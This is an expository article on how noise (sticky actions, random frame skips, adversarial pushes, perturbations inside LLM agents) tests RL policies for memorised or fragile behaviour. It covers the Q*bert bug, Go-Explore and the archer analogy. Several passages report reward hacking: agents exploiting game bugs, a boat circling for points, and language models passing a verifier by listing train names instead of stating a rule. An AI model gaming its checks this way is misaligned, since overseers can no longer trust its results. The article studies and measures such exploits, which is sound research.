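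The main drawback of random actions is that they can be ones no sensible player would choose. Machado and colleagues illustrate this with Q\*bert, in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and loses a life by hopping off the edge.

Suppose the player is in mid-hop towards a cube at the edge, and would hop off if the agent kept pushing the joystick the same way. Under sticky actions, the agent can let go of the joystick before the player lands. The old push still applies n frames later only if the environment repeats it n times in a row, which has probability 0.25^n. This is about one in 1,000 for five frames and one in a million for ten. Once the "do nothing" action takes effect, any repeat also does nothing, so the player can stand at the edge for as long as the agent keeps choosing it.

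Standing still does not protect the player against random actions. Suppose the environment replaces 5% of actions, one in six legal actions leads off the edge, and a single frame of input is enough to start a hop. A player standing at the edge then has a 0.8% chance of falling on each frame, or about 40% over one second. This noise changes the task because the best policy now has to avoid edges, even though disturbances are five times rarer than under sticky actions.

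With a random delay, an old action continues until the delay ends, even if the agent has since chosen another. If the delay outlasts the hop, the player goes over the edge even if the agent let go of the joystick in advance. Sticky actions, by contrast, give the agent a new chance to change course at every frame.

Either the researcher or the environment can add the noise. Hausknecht and Stone saw problems with building random actions into the ALE. If the emulator replaces an action without signaling the change, the agent lacks information that its learning algorithm may need. If it signals the change, every algorithm needs a more complicated interface to the game. They thought the least bad option was to agree on a standard rate of random actions and trust researchers to apply and report it themselves. The ALE's sticky actions are instead part of the environment, so an agent can't switch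 them off.

### Varying how long an action lasts

OpenAI's Gym, a collection of environments for reinforcement learning, used *random frame skips*. The agent chooses an action, and the game repeats it for a random number of frames before the agent chooses again. Of the alternatives they discuss, Machado and colleagues consider this the closest to sticky actions, since both disturb timing without introducing actions the agent didn't choose.

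With sticky actions and a fixed frame skip, a replay agent sends its hundredth action at the same frame in every episode, even if some earlier actions started late. With random frame skips, timing errors accumulate because every action that runs long or short shifts all the later ones. If actions last two, three or four frames with equal probability, a replay is typically about eight frames early or late after 100 actions and 16 after 400. A plan that depends on meeting a moving object at the right moment may still work after a few late button presses, but it will eventually miss if its whole schedule drifts.

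A memorised policy can pass if its actions don't depend on timing, like the network that always presses Up in Freeway. A policy could also use something on the screen as a clock to look up the action for the current moment, which would correct most of the timing drift without any real understanding of the game.

Machado and colleagues list several other drawbacks of random frame skips. The agent can't react to anything that happens while an action is running, but it has perfect reaction time when it chooses a new action, because that action takes effect immediately. The skips also complicate learning. Most agents discount future rewards by a fixed factor per decision, so if decisions cover varying amounts of time, the discount per second becomes random.

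In an *asynchronous environment*, the game or robot keeps running while the agent calculates, and unpredictable communication delays change when each action arrives. Machado and colleagues give Minecraft, StarCraft and robots as examples. These delays discourage memorisation without anyone having to design the noise, and they are realistic for a robot. However, the amount of noise depends on the equipment, so another laboratory may be unable to reproduce a result. If communication is fast enough, the delays effectively vanish and the environment becomes deterministic, so a policy that replays a sequence of actions could pass on a fast machine after failing on a slow one.

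### How the choice affects comparisons between agents

The choice of scheme can affect which learning method appears best, so it matters even to researchers who aren't interested in replay agents. It did not change the ranking in *Dopamine*'s comparison of DQN and Rainbow, where Rainbow led with sticky actions on or off. Rainbow's apparent improvement under noise in Space Invaders is more surprising, because Hausknecht and Stone had expected any randomness imposed from outside the game to make a learning agent worse. The improvement may be chance, or the noise may have helped Rainbow explore during training.

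A wider comparison in *Dopamine* was less reassuring. It added two more successors of DQN, C51 and IQN, which predict a range of possible future scores instead of a single average. With the four agents' published settings, which did not include sticky actions, C51 led in Seaquest by a large margin, followed by Rainbow and then IQN. With *Dopamine*'s default settings, which include sticky actions, IQN took the lead early and kept it. In Space Invaders, the agents' relative performance did not appear to change.

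Sticky actions may not have caused the reversal in Seaquest. *Dopamine*'s settings also changed how often some agents explore, and whether an episode ends when the player loses one life or only when the game is over. A separate test showed that the rule for ending episodes can change scores dramatically. Whatever the cause, a reader who compared C51's score from one article with IQN's from another could easily draw the wrong conclusion about which method is better.

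### What the software uses now

The ALE's default stickiness is 25% because, according to the Farama Foundation's current documentation, this was the highest value at which human testers could not detect any lag in the controls. That limit is based on what people notice while playing, so some memorised policies may need more noise before they fail.

The Farama Foundation has also reduced the number of versions to choose from. It moved the Atari documentation from Gymnasium, the successor to Gym, to the ALE's own website in September 2024, as the Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes* record. With version 0.11 of the ALE, it then cut the registered Atari environments from 960 to 210, keeping two for each game:

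| Environment name | Frames per action | Chance of repeating the previous action |
|---|---|---|
| ALE/Pong-v5 | 4 | 25% |
| PongNoFrameskip-v4 | 1 | 0% |

The Farama Foundation says that the v5 environments follow practices researchers have recommended, and that it kept the NoFrameskip-v4 environments because they are the most popular. If they are, many recent Atari experiments probably started from an environment with no randomness of its own. Researchers can still add randomness in their own code, through no-op starts or random actions, so a reader can't tell from the environment's name alone what kind of noise an agent faced.

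The older Pong-v0 and Pong-v4 environments used random frame skips automatically, but in version 0.11 users have to specify a range of frame counts to turn them on.

### Random noise and worst-case disturbance

In all these schemes, the disturbances don't depend on what the agent is doing. A policy can cope with nearly all of them and still have a weakness that random noise is unlikely to expose. An *adversarial* test looks for that weakness by using the disturbance that does the most damage.

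*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compares random and adversarial disturbances on simulated walking bodies. The actions are continuous numbers that control the joints. At each step, the tester adds a disturbance δ to the action, and no component of δ may exceed a limit ε. The tester can draw δ at random, always use the maximum size in a random direction, or choose δ to lower the policy's expected reward.

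The strongest attack also takes into account that the attacker will strike again at every later step. It relies on an estimate of what an action a in state s is worth under continued attack:

Q(s, a) = r + γ · E[ min over δ of Q(s′, a′ + δ) ]

Here r is the immediate reward, γ is the discount on future rewards, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy chooses there. E is the average over the possible next states and actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the same equation without the minimum. A weaker attack uses this ordinary estimate, so it picks the most harmful disturbance for the current step as if no later step would be disturbed.

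Nie and colleagues trained PPO without disturbances on several bodies and averaged its scores over ten training runs:

| Disturbance during the test | Ant | Walker2d | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,964 | 4,324 | 3,180 |
| Random size and direction | 2,429 | 4,283 | 2,916 |
| Maximum size, random direction | 1,876 | 3,992 | 2,713 |
| Chosen to do harm, one step at a time | 540 | 2,511 | 1,551 |
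| Chosen to do harm, allowing for later attacks | −114 | 1,319 | 1,473 |

On Walker2d, a two-legged body, random noise lowered PPO's score by 1% and the strongest attack lowered it by 69%. Disturbances of maximum size in random directions lowered it by 8%, so size explains only a small part of the difference. Most of the damage comes from coordination between pushes. Random pushes tend to cancel out. The sum of 100 pushes drawn uniformly between −ε and ε is typically about 6ε, while 100 pushes of size ε in the same direction add up to 100ε. A walking controller corrects itself between pushes, so the real effects don't add up this way, but a persistent push in a bad direction is clearly harder to correct than a scattered one.

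Random noise is the better test for dependence on one trajectory, because a policy that fails only under attack hasn't necessarily memorised anything. PPO on Walker2d kept 99% of its score under random noise, which it could hardly have done by replaying a fixed sequence that needed exact timing. An adversarial test is more useful when someone might deliberately interfere with the controller, or when a rare combination of errors would cause serious harm. But the attack is based on learned estimates, so a worse disturbance may exist.

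Training with random noise gave little reliable protection against the attacks. On Ant, it raised PPO's score under the strongest attack from −114 to 58, which is well within the margin of error. On Walker2d, the score fell from 1,319 to 899. The noise helped more with TD3, another learning algorithm, raising its score on Ant under the strongest attack from 719 to 2,130.

Training against an active attacker can make a policy too cautious. Nie and colleagues tested an earlier method of this kind on Ant, where it scored only 705 without disturbance, compared with 5,548 for ordinary TD3. Their own method builds the worst-case estimate into training without a separate attacker, and also gives some weight to the policy's ordinary performance. It scored 6,228 without disturbance and 2,853 under the strongest attack.

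### Noise inside a language model

Experimenters can also disturb the policy's own calculations. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, using agents built on a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They used reinforcement learning to train one set of agents on ALFWorld, where an agent does household tasks by typing commands, and another on WebShop, where it searches for a product and buys it. They then stopped training and damaged the models in several ways, without changing the tasks or websites.

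In one test, they multiplied each internal signal h in the model's feed-forward layers by a random factor close to 1:

h → (1 + ξ)h, where ξ has mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

They also removed parts of the network and stored its weights at lower precision, as companies do to make models cheaper to run.

| Change to the model | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6% | 57.0% |
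| Random factors, σ = 0.05 | 87.2% | 53.5% |
| Random factors, σ = 0.10 | 84.8% | 45.9% |
| Random factors, σ = 0.20 | 65.0% | 18.7% |
| Weights stored in 6 bits | 87.0% | 45.2% |
| Least important 20% of feed-forward channels removed | 41.7% | 2.3% |

The agents failed in several ways. One ALFWorld agent kept leaving out the tags that mark its text as a command, so the environment ignored otherwise valid commands. Another put a CD in a safe, as instructed, then took it out again. A WebShop agent with 6-bit weights found the right product and selected the right size, then clicked that size 11 more times until it ran out of steps, without ever pressing "Buy Now".

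The experiment can't establish that the agent clicks repeatedly because it is unable to recover from a slip, though it looks that way. Sticky actions put the agent in an unintended situation but leave its policy intact. Noise inside the model also makes the policy worse, so the agent may be making a new mistake at each step. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter could disturb the model for a single step, restore it, and see whether the agent still completes the task.

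Wang and colleagues also trained agents with noise inside the model. Applying the same amount to every channel helped on ALFWorld, where success at σ = 0.20 rose from 65.0% to 72.3% and success without noise did not fall. On WebShop, it lowered success without noise from 57.0% to 50.6% and did not improve success under noise. They got better results by applying less noise to the channels that most affected the agent's learning. WebShop success then rose to 60.0% without noise and 30.1% at σ = 0.20. Unlike randomized-NEAT, this agent became more robust without losing ordinary performance.

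## The Q*bert bug: an exploit that works on some runs and not others

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolution strategy to train a neural network to play the Atari game Q\*bert. This method changes a network's weights at random and favours the changes that score well. The network scored nearly a million points by triggering a bug, but it did so in only eight of 30 test rollouts. The rollouts differed only in the length of the no-op start, the period at the beginning of a game when the network takes no action.

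### How the evolution strategy works

The network has about 1.7 million weights. It always takes the action to which it gives the highest value, so its play has no randomness of its own. Training starts from random weights θ and repeats four steps:

1. Make 798 copies of the network. Change the weights of each copy to θ + σε, where σ is a fixed step size and ε is a list of 1.7 million random numbers from a normal distribution.
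2. Have each copy play one episode.
3. Rank the copies by score and keep the ε of the best 50.
4. Add σ times a weighted average of those 50 lists to θ, then discard the copies.

The copy ranked i gets a weight in the average proportional to log(50.5) − log(i). First place gets 8.2% of the total weight, tenth place 3.4% and fiftieth place 0.02%. Only the ranks matter, so a copy that comes first with a million points gets the same weight as one that comes first with 20,000.

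Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested whether a simpler evolution strategy, of a kind dating from the 1970s, could match the one OpenAI published in 2017. They trained both on eight Atari games, three times per game.

### Why one episode per copy rewards luck

Training used no-op starts of up to 30 frames, so on average about 26 of the 798 copies played from each of the 31 possible starts. A copy's score depends on its weights and its start, and one episode isn't enough to separate their effects.

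Suppose every copy can trigger the bug from eight of the 31 starts. About 206 copies will draw one of those starts, and they will take all 50 top places, so the update to θ will contain no information about the starts from which the copies fail. Selection still favours reliability somewhat, because a copy that can trigger the bug from 16 starts is twice as likely to draw one that works, but it gives a reliable copy no advantage over a lucky one when both score a million.

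Luck can affect which copy scores best even without a rare, huge score. If all 798 copies were equally good and their scores differed only by normally distributed chance, the best score would typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average.

The evolution strategy averages 50 copies, which cancels some of the luck, and then discards them all, so a lucky score counts only once. Lucky scores do more harm in algorithms that keep their best solutions. *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a slow walking controller that looks like the fastest because of a sensor glitch. The algorithm keeps it, and only an even luckier controller can replace it. The paper's remedy is to spend a quarter of all evaluations on retesting solutions that the algorithm has already kept. Testing every new solution many times would be more thorough, but it takes many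 more evaluations and can throw out fragile solutions that would have led to better ones.

### The blinking platforms

A player completes a level of Q\*bert by hopping on every cube of the pyramid to change its colour. The network completes the first level and then hops around, seemingly at random. The cubes start to blink and the game rapidly adds points until the episode reaches its time limit, without moving on to the second level. Chrabaszcz and colleagues don't know why this happens.

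The published version of *Back to Basics* notes that the bug also works on an original Atari console, so it is in the game and not the emulator. In a forum thread that mckafka99 (2018) started, a player called gsampson35 explains that people can trigger it by hand if they follow the network's route, pause for a split second when the level ends, and then move. Another player, FujiSkunk, recognised the glitch from years earlier, when it tended to appear if they moved the joystick during the end-of-level bonus, but never consistently. The BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* reported that no human player was believed to have found the network's tricks. That seems too strong given FujiSkunk's account, although FujiSkunk doesn't remember noticing the extra points.

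Machado and colleagues had already mentioned a perfectly timed Q\*bert exploit in 2017, crediting it in a footnote to a personal communication from Ziyu Wang. The footnote gives no details, so it is unclear whether this was the same bug.

### What the average hides

Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested each finished policy in 30 rollouts with up to 30 random no-ops. The table shows the Q\*bert results after the full training time for OpenAI's method and for the simple method when it keeps the best 50 copies.

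| Training method | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Simple evolution strategy | 263,242 | 433,050 |
| Simple evolution strategy | 16,673.3 | 6.2 |
| Simple evolution strategy | 5,136.7 | 4,093.9 |
| OpenAI's evolution strategy | 12,775 | 0 |
| OpenAI's evolution strategy | 5,075 | 0 |
| OpenAI's evolution strategy | 4,300 | 0 |

The policy in the first row is evidently the one that triggers the bug. Chrabaszcz and colleagues say that 22 of its 30 rollouts had low scores. If the eight successes all scored H and the 22 failures all scored L, then

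(8H + 22L) / 30 = 263,242

(H − L) · √(8 · 22) / 30 = 433,050

The solution is H ≈ 981,000 and L ≈ 2,100. The real scores presumably varied a little within each group, but this value of H fits the description of a score close to a million.

No rollout would then have scored near 263,242. A typical rollout scored about 2,100, an eighth of what the policy in the second row scored every time. For a respectable score in a single game, the second policy is the better choice, even though its average is 16 times lower.

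The average also distorts the comparison between the two methods. Chrabaszcz and colleagues paired the policies in order of average score and used a Mann-Whitney test to check whether each pair's results differed significantly. They count the million-point policy's result among nine significant wins for the simple method. But the test compares ranks, not averages, and the OpenAI policy in that pair scored 12,775 in every rollout, which is higher than most, and perhaps all, of the million-point policy's 22 failures. If one rollout is drawn from each policy, OpenAI's scores higher about 73% of the time, so the significant difference in ranks probably favors OpenAI's method.

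### How many rollouts a claim of reliability needs

Eight successes in 30 rollouts is a rate of 27%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 44%. Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points either side of the estimate would take roughly 300 rollouts.

A few rollouts are enough to expose a policy this unreliable, which would succeed five times in a row only about once in 740 attempts. Showing that a policy is reliable takes many more. A policy with success rate r succeeds in n independent rollouts with probability r^n. To claim a success rate above r with 95% confidence after n successes and no failures, a tester needs r^n to be at most 0.05, so

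n ≥ log(0.05) / log(r).

| Success rate claimed | Rollouts needed with no failures | Rollouts needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Over 95% | 59 | 93 |
| Over 99% | 299 | 473 |

Thirty perfect rollouts therefore support a claim of about 90% reliability. At that level, a robot that repeats a task 1,000 times a day could still fail 100 times.

These numbers apply only to the kind of variation tested. No-op starts leave the rest of the game deterministic, so a deterministic policy always gets the same result after a given wait. Thirty random draws from 31 waits include only about 19 different ones on average, and the rest are repeats. Trying each wait once would be better, because it gives the exact success rate for no-op starts. More rollouts after that add nothing, and even 299 successes would come from at most 31 trajectories. Sticky actions disturb each rollout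 differently, so additional rollouts keep providing new evidence.

### Thirty identical scores

Chrabaszcz and colleagues tried keeping between 10 and 400 copies, but their main comparison uses 50. It covers the six Q\*bert policies above and six more saved partway through the same training runs. Nine of these 12 policies each got the same score in all 30 of their rollouts, and all nine scores are multiples of 25. The policy that averaged 16,673.3 came close to a constant score, since 28 scores of 16,675 and two of 16,650 would give that average and its standard deviation of 6.2.

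A standard deviation of zero could mean that the policy reliably copes with every start and earns the same total each time. Pong policies that always win 21–0 may do this, because 21 is the maximum score. In Q\*bert, though, a policy that met enemies at different moments and adapted to them would be very unlikely to finish on exactly 12,775 points 30 times.

It seems more likely that the waits often made no difference. The game may ignore the joystick for its first few frames, for example, or a wait may change only a counter that matters later. In that case, the 30 rollouts were 30 copies of one trajectory. But the waits must have some effect in Q\*bert, because they decided whether the million-point policy succeeded. A tester could settle the question by comparing recordings of the rollouts instead of their scores, or by testing the same policies with sticky actions.

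No-op starts did expose fragile play in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a brick wall. The best policy made a hole at one side of the wall and sent the ball through it, a legitimate and very effective strategy. It averaged 105.7 points with a standard deviation of 158, because it lost almost immediately from some starts.

Perhaps surprisingly, an evolution strategy produced these fragile policies. The method scores many slightly altered copies of a network, and scientists at Uber had argued in 2017 that it therefore finds weights that tolerate small changes. They left open whether such networks also tolerate changes in the environment. Chrabaszcz and colleagues found that even their best networks failed to do so in some games.

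In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) later scaled up an evolution strategy to fine-tune language models with billions of weights. They report that it was less susceptible than reinforcement learning to *reward hacking*, which means earning reward in ways the designers didn't intend. The Q\*bert result is a reason not to assume that this holds for every task.

### Exploits that tolerate variation

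The same experiments produced another Q\*bert exploit, which appears to be much more reliable. The player waits for an enemy to come close, then jumps off the pyramid. The enemy follows and dies, which earns points, and the player repeats the trick instead of completing the level. The preprint of *Back to Basics* said that each kill earned enough points to replace the lost life. The published version corrects this, saying that a known bug stops the game from counting the jump as a lost life, so the player can continue indefinitely.

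Human players can do this too. FujiSkunk describes luring the enemy to the top cube and jumping off as it arrives, and says this "does work every time". A person's timing varies by at least a few frames, so the trick must tolerate errors of that size. Each jump also returns the player to a similar situation, so a late jump needn't spoil the next one. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not report a separate noise test for this policy, but a closed-loop version could probably pass one.

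An exploit can work reliably without depending on a bug. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but they earn points by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

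The CoastRunners agent had to time its turns, but it probably wasn't replaying a fixed sequence. OpenAI was using its Universe platform, which ran games in real time through a remote desktop connection. According to OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), agents had to cope with fluctuating delays, and their reaction time over the public internet averaged around 150 milliseconds. OpenAI doesn't give the delays for CoastRunners or report a test with added noise, but the boat kept circling after collisions, so it must have been correcting its course.

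DeepMind (2020) notes that the reward for hitting targets had made circling the optimal policy. A better learning algorithm would therefore circle more reliably, and training under noise would teach the controller to return to the lagoon when knocked out of it. The reward needs to change. For example, the game could give each position a value Φ that rises along the course, and reward each move with Φ(new position) − Φ(old position). Any circle back to the same position would then earn zero in total.

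### Exploits that noise leaves in place

Noise makes fragile solutions less attractive, whether or not they are wanted, but it may not remove even a fragile exploit if the reward is large enough. Suppose a learner maximises its average score and must choose between a steady 16,675 points and a bug that earns 981,000 when it works and 2,100 when it doesn't. The bug has the higher average if it works more than 1.5% of the time. At a stickiness of 25%, a sequence with 14 exactly timed changes of action would still work in 1.8% of attempts. Averaging more episodes per candidate wouldn't help, because the bug's true average is higher. The learner would need a different objective, such as the median score.

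Tests of reward exploits under random disturbance still seem rare. The closest recent work varies the task instead. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that explains which trains go east, such as "trains with a red car". Some models just listed the eastbound trains by name, which is enough to pass a program that checks only whether each train gets the right label. The researchers then renamed the trains and cars and checked the same answers again, a test that a real rule passes but a list of the old names fails.

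GPT-5-mini gave no such answers at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 gave none, though they differ from GPT-5-mini in many ways. Helff and colleagues got firmer evidence by training two copies of one model, rewarding one with the ordinary check and the other with the renamed version. The first copy increasingly passed the ordinary check with answers that failed after renaming, while the second showed almost no gap between the two checks. Renaming works here because the shortcut depends on particular names, much as a replayed sequence depends on exact timing. It would not catch a shortcut that works whatever the names are, and the experiments cover only one kind of puzzle.

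Errors in the reward itself can also be random or systematic. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) contrasts findings that training tolerates up to 20% noise in the program that checks answers with findings that systematic errors can slow learning, stall it or make it collapse. A systematic error rewards the same wrong answer every time, which gives the model a behaviour to repeat that random errors don't.

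For exploits of that kind, closing the loophole is more direct than adding noise. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests language-model agents that use software tools, measures such as restricting access to files and protecting the scoring process cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents completed about as many tasks as before, 82.8% compared with 83.2%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluating language models, recommends that reports of reward hacking include the number of independent runs and whether the behaviour continues after testers close the loophole.

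## Go-Explore: finding a fragile solution first and making it robust afterwards

An action sequence that works only in a deterministic game can still show where the rewards are. Go-Explore, an algorithm from Uber AI Labs, first searches a deterministic game for a high-scoring sequence. In a second phase, which its developers call *robustification*, it trains a neural network to score at least as well under noise.

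In *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018) reported average scores of over 400,000 on an Atari game where the previous best average was 11,347. The announcement started an argument about whether a learning program should have to face noise during training or only during testing.

### Why random play rarely finds a reward

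In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player explores rooms full of traps. The first reward is a key in the opening room. To reach it, the player has to get down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, estimated that random actions earn a reward about once in half a million steps. *Pitfall* is even harder. Its 32 treasures are scattered over 255 rooms, and many actions lose points, so learning programs usually ended up doing nothing.

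Earlier methods gave the program a bonus for reaching unfamiliar places. Lehman and colleagues think this fails partly because the bonus shrinks with each visit. If the program leaves an area half explored, it has already used up the bonus that would have drawn it back.

Random exploratory actions can also prevent the program from returning to a promising room. Suppose the room is 300 precise actions from the start, and the program replaces 5% of its actions with random ones. If any random action ruins the attempt, the program reaches the room about once in 5 million attempts.

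### Searching with an archive

Go-Explore avoids both problems by keeping an archive of places it has reached, with a route to each. It groups similar game states into *cells*. The simplest version shrinks each screen to an 11-by-8 image in eight shades of grey and treats all screens that produce the same image as one cell. The search then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a cell from the archive, usually favouring those it has rarely visited.
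2. Return to that cell without exploring on the way.
3. Take random actions for 100 decisions, or about seven seconds of play, repeating the previous action 95% of the time.
4. Store the route to every new cell. If a cell is already in the archive, replace its route when the new one has a higher score, or the same score in fewer steps.

The search can return to a cell by replaying the stored actions, which works because the game is deterministic. It can also reload a saved copy of the emulator's state. Lehman and colleagues report that Go-Explore finished the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* 45 times faster by reloading than by replaying. This phase uses no neural network.

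Like the Brute's best plans, the stored routes are open-loop sequences that depend on exact repetition, so the search can't combine them. If it finds a better route to cell B, which lies on the stored route to cell C, Go-Explore still keeps the old route to C. The new route may arrive in a slightly different state within cell B, and the remaining actions may then miss C.

In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) ran this search 100 times on *Montezuma's Revenge*. It finished the first level in 57 runs, after about 11 hours on average on one 22-core machine. In 51 of those runs, the highest-scoring route used a bug called the "treasure room curse". A specific sequence of actions stops the game from moving on to the next level, so the player stays in a room where gems worth 1,000 points each keep appearing. The team removed these routes before robustification, so the experiment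 doesn't show whether a policy could have learned to trigger the bug reliably.

### Learning a demonstration backwards

For the second phase, the Uber team adapted the *backward algorithm*, which Salimans and Chen had designed to learn from a recording of a person's play. Training begins near the end of the recording, where the policy has only a little left to do. Once the policy matches or beats the recorded score for that last part often enough, the algorithm moves the starting point slightly earlier. This continues until the policy plays from the start of the game.

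OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) illustrates this with the first key. The agent starts in front of the key and needs only one jump. Later it starts halfway up the ladder, then in front of the skull, then on the rope. At each later stage it has already learned most of the remaining route, so random exploration has to find only a short new piece.

Salimans and Chen measured how much the backward algorithm shortens training in a toy task with N positions along a cliff. At each position, one of two actions moves the player forward and the other sends it over the edge. The only reward is at the far end. A player that always starts at the beginning needs about 2^N random steps to find the reward. With the backward algorithm, the training time grows with N². For N = 20, 2^N is about a million and N² is 400, though the actual training times also depend on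 constant factors.

The policy maximises its own score and doesn't have to copy the recorded actions, so it can take shortcuts or collect items that the demonstrator missed. It also has to cope with some variation, because it chooses its actions partly at random and rarely reaches a later point in exactly the recorded state.

That variation did not make Salimans and Chen's own policy robust. They trained it for about 50 billion frames on a single demonstration worth 71,500 points, and it scored 74,500. No-op starts of up to 30 frames did little harm, and most rollouts still matched the demonstration. With sticky actions the average fell to 10,000, and with occasional random actions it fell to 8,400. A policy can therefore pass a common test such as no-op starts and still lose 87% of its score with sticky actions. In informal trials, human players' scores also fell under such disturbances,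 but by less.

One possible cause is that the algorithm moves the starting point back as soon as 20% of rollouts match the demonstration, so training can reach the start of the game while most of the policy's runs still fall short.

Go-Explore can generate as many demonstrations as it needs, and using more of them helped. When Ecoffet and colleagues trained on one demonstration of the first level, 40% of attempts succeeded. With ten demonstrations from separate searches, all five attempts succeeded. They added noise to the game throughout this training.

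### What sticky actions did to the scores

In the first experiments, robustification used only no-op starts. On 3 and 12 December 2018, Lehman and colleagues added notes to their post with results for sticky actions. They first tested the existing networks, then trained new ones under sticky actions.

In the table, "domain knowledge" means that the search defined its cells by facts about the game, such as the player's position and room. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, these facts also included the level and the keys held. Hand-written code read them from the screen during the search, while the final networks received only pixels as input.

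| Game | Trained and tested with no-op starts | Same networks, tested with sticky actions | Retrained and tested with sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge*, with domain knowledge | 469,209 | 72,543 | 281,264 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge*, without | 35,410 | 19,540 | 33,836 |
| *Pitfall*, with domain knowledge | about 21,000 | 4,655 | 20,527 |

The Brute experiment had no equivalent of the middle column because every agent in it retrained under noise. Here the frozen networks lost 45% to 85% of their points, so practising with varied starts did not prepare them well for disturbances during play. Even so, all the scores on *Montezuma's Revenge* stayed above the previous record of 11,347, so the networks had evidently learned more than a list of button presses.

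The largest drop, 85%, overstates how much worse the policy plays at each level, because small errors accumulate over a long game. Levels after the third are nearly identical, so suppose a run has the same probability f of ending at each level. It then finishes (1 − f)/f levels on average. The original networks finished 29 levels on average, which gives an f of 3.3%, and earned about 16,000 points per level. At that rate, the frozen policy's score of 72,543 corresponds to about four and a half levels, which gives an f of 18%. The frozen policy would thus still complete more than four out of five levels it attempts.

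Retraining restored nearly all the points in two rows but only 60% of them in the first. We can't tell from this how much harder sticky actions make the game, because the training lengths may differ. Lehman and colleagues ran some of the retraining for longer than they had for an earlier talk, and thought that more training would raise the scores further.

In *Pitfall*, one retrained network reached 64,616 points in its best run after learning from a demonstration that scored 22,505. It must have applied skills from the demonstration to parts of the game the demonstration didn't cover.

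### Whether the training needs noise

Lehman and colleagues agree that a finished policy should be tested with noise, but argue that the search for it often doesn't need noise. Reinforcement learning takes enormous amounts of practice and tries unsafe actions during training, so they expect most applications to train in simulators. A simulator can usually be made deterministic, and it can return to any saved state. They see no reason for a team building a disaster-rescue robot to reject a policy that reliably finds survivors just because its training began without noise.

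The Go-Explore paper acknowledges that some learning has to happen under noise, for example when no good simulator exists. It therefore suggests two versions of each benchmark, one with noise only in the test and one with noise in training as well. It claims the record only for the first version. Random Network Distillation, a method that rewards exploration, held the record for the second at the time.

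Alex Irpan raised several objections in a blog post on the day of the original announcement. One was that Uber had tested with no-op starts, while the previous record holder had also been tested with sticky actions. He thought retraining under sticky actions would easily fix this, and Uber did so for the December results.

Irpan cared more about the resets. Both phases of Go-Explore place the player in chosen states, which an ordinary learning program can't do. He cites work on simulated robots in which starting from a wider range of states helped more than almost any change to the algorithm or network. A comparison between a method with resets and one without them may therefore be weak evidence of which one learns better.

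Irpan's disagreement with Uber is partly about what a benchmark is for. People accept any means of winning at chess or driving a car safely, because they want the result itself. Few people need a program that plays *Montezuma's Revenge*. Irpan sees the game as a test in which researchers deliberately withhold information to find out which methods will work on other problems. On that view, a solution that relies on resets is useful only for problems that permit them.

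Lehman and colleagues have a good answer for problems where a simulator is available, and their proposal for two benchmarks would make the comparison fairer. But Irpan's most serious objection applies even to those problems.

### The archer and the wind

A search without noise may find a solution that no policy can carry out reliably. Irpan imagines an archer with two targets, one with a tiny bullseye worth 100 points and the other with a wide bullseye worth 50. A perfect archer should choose the tiny one on a still day, but the wide one is better in strong, unpredictable wind.

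If the archer hits the tiny bullseye with probability p and the wide one with probability q, the tiny one is worth choosing only when 100p > 50q, or p > q/2. Suppose their radii are 5 cm and 30 cm, and the wind scatters arrows around the point of aim in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in each direction. The chance of landing within radius R is

1 − e^(−R²/2σ²).

| Scatter σ | Hits tiny bullseye | Average points | Hits wide bullseye | Average points |
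|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100 | 100% | 50 |
| 2 cm | 96% | 96 | 100% | 50 |
| 5 cm | 39% | 39 | 100% | 50 |
| 10 cm | 12% | 12 | 99% | 49 |
| 20 cm | 3% | 3 | 68% | 34 |

A deterministic search uses only the first row, so it always produces a demonstration of the tiny bullseye. The wide one is better once the scatter exceeds about 4 cm.

Whether developers can detect the problem depends on the amount of wind. With a scatter of 20 cm, even perfect aim matches the demonstration in only 3% of attempts. This is below the backward algorithm's 20% threshold, so the starting point never moves back, and developers can see that training has stalled. With a scatter of 5 cm, perfect aim matches the demonstration in 39% of attempts, which is enough for training to proceed. The resulting policy can average 39 points when 50 were available, and nothing in the procedure reveals the loss.

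The policy might switch to the wide bullseye when it starts early enough to choose a target, because that raises its average score. But 50 points is less than the demonstration's 100, so the algorithm would count each of those shots as a failure.

The Q\*bert bug resembles the tiny bullseye, but its reward is large enough to make up for its low success rate.

### Crossing a highway one lane at a time

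Ecoffet and colleagues themselves describe a similar weakness, which they call the "busy-highway problem". A robot has to cross a highway. It can walk through the traffic, which no policy can do safely, or take a longer route over a bridge.

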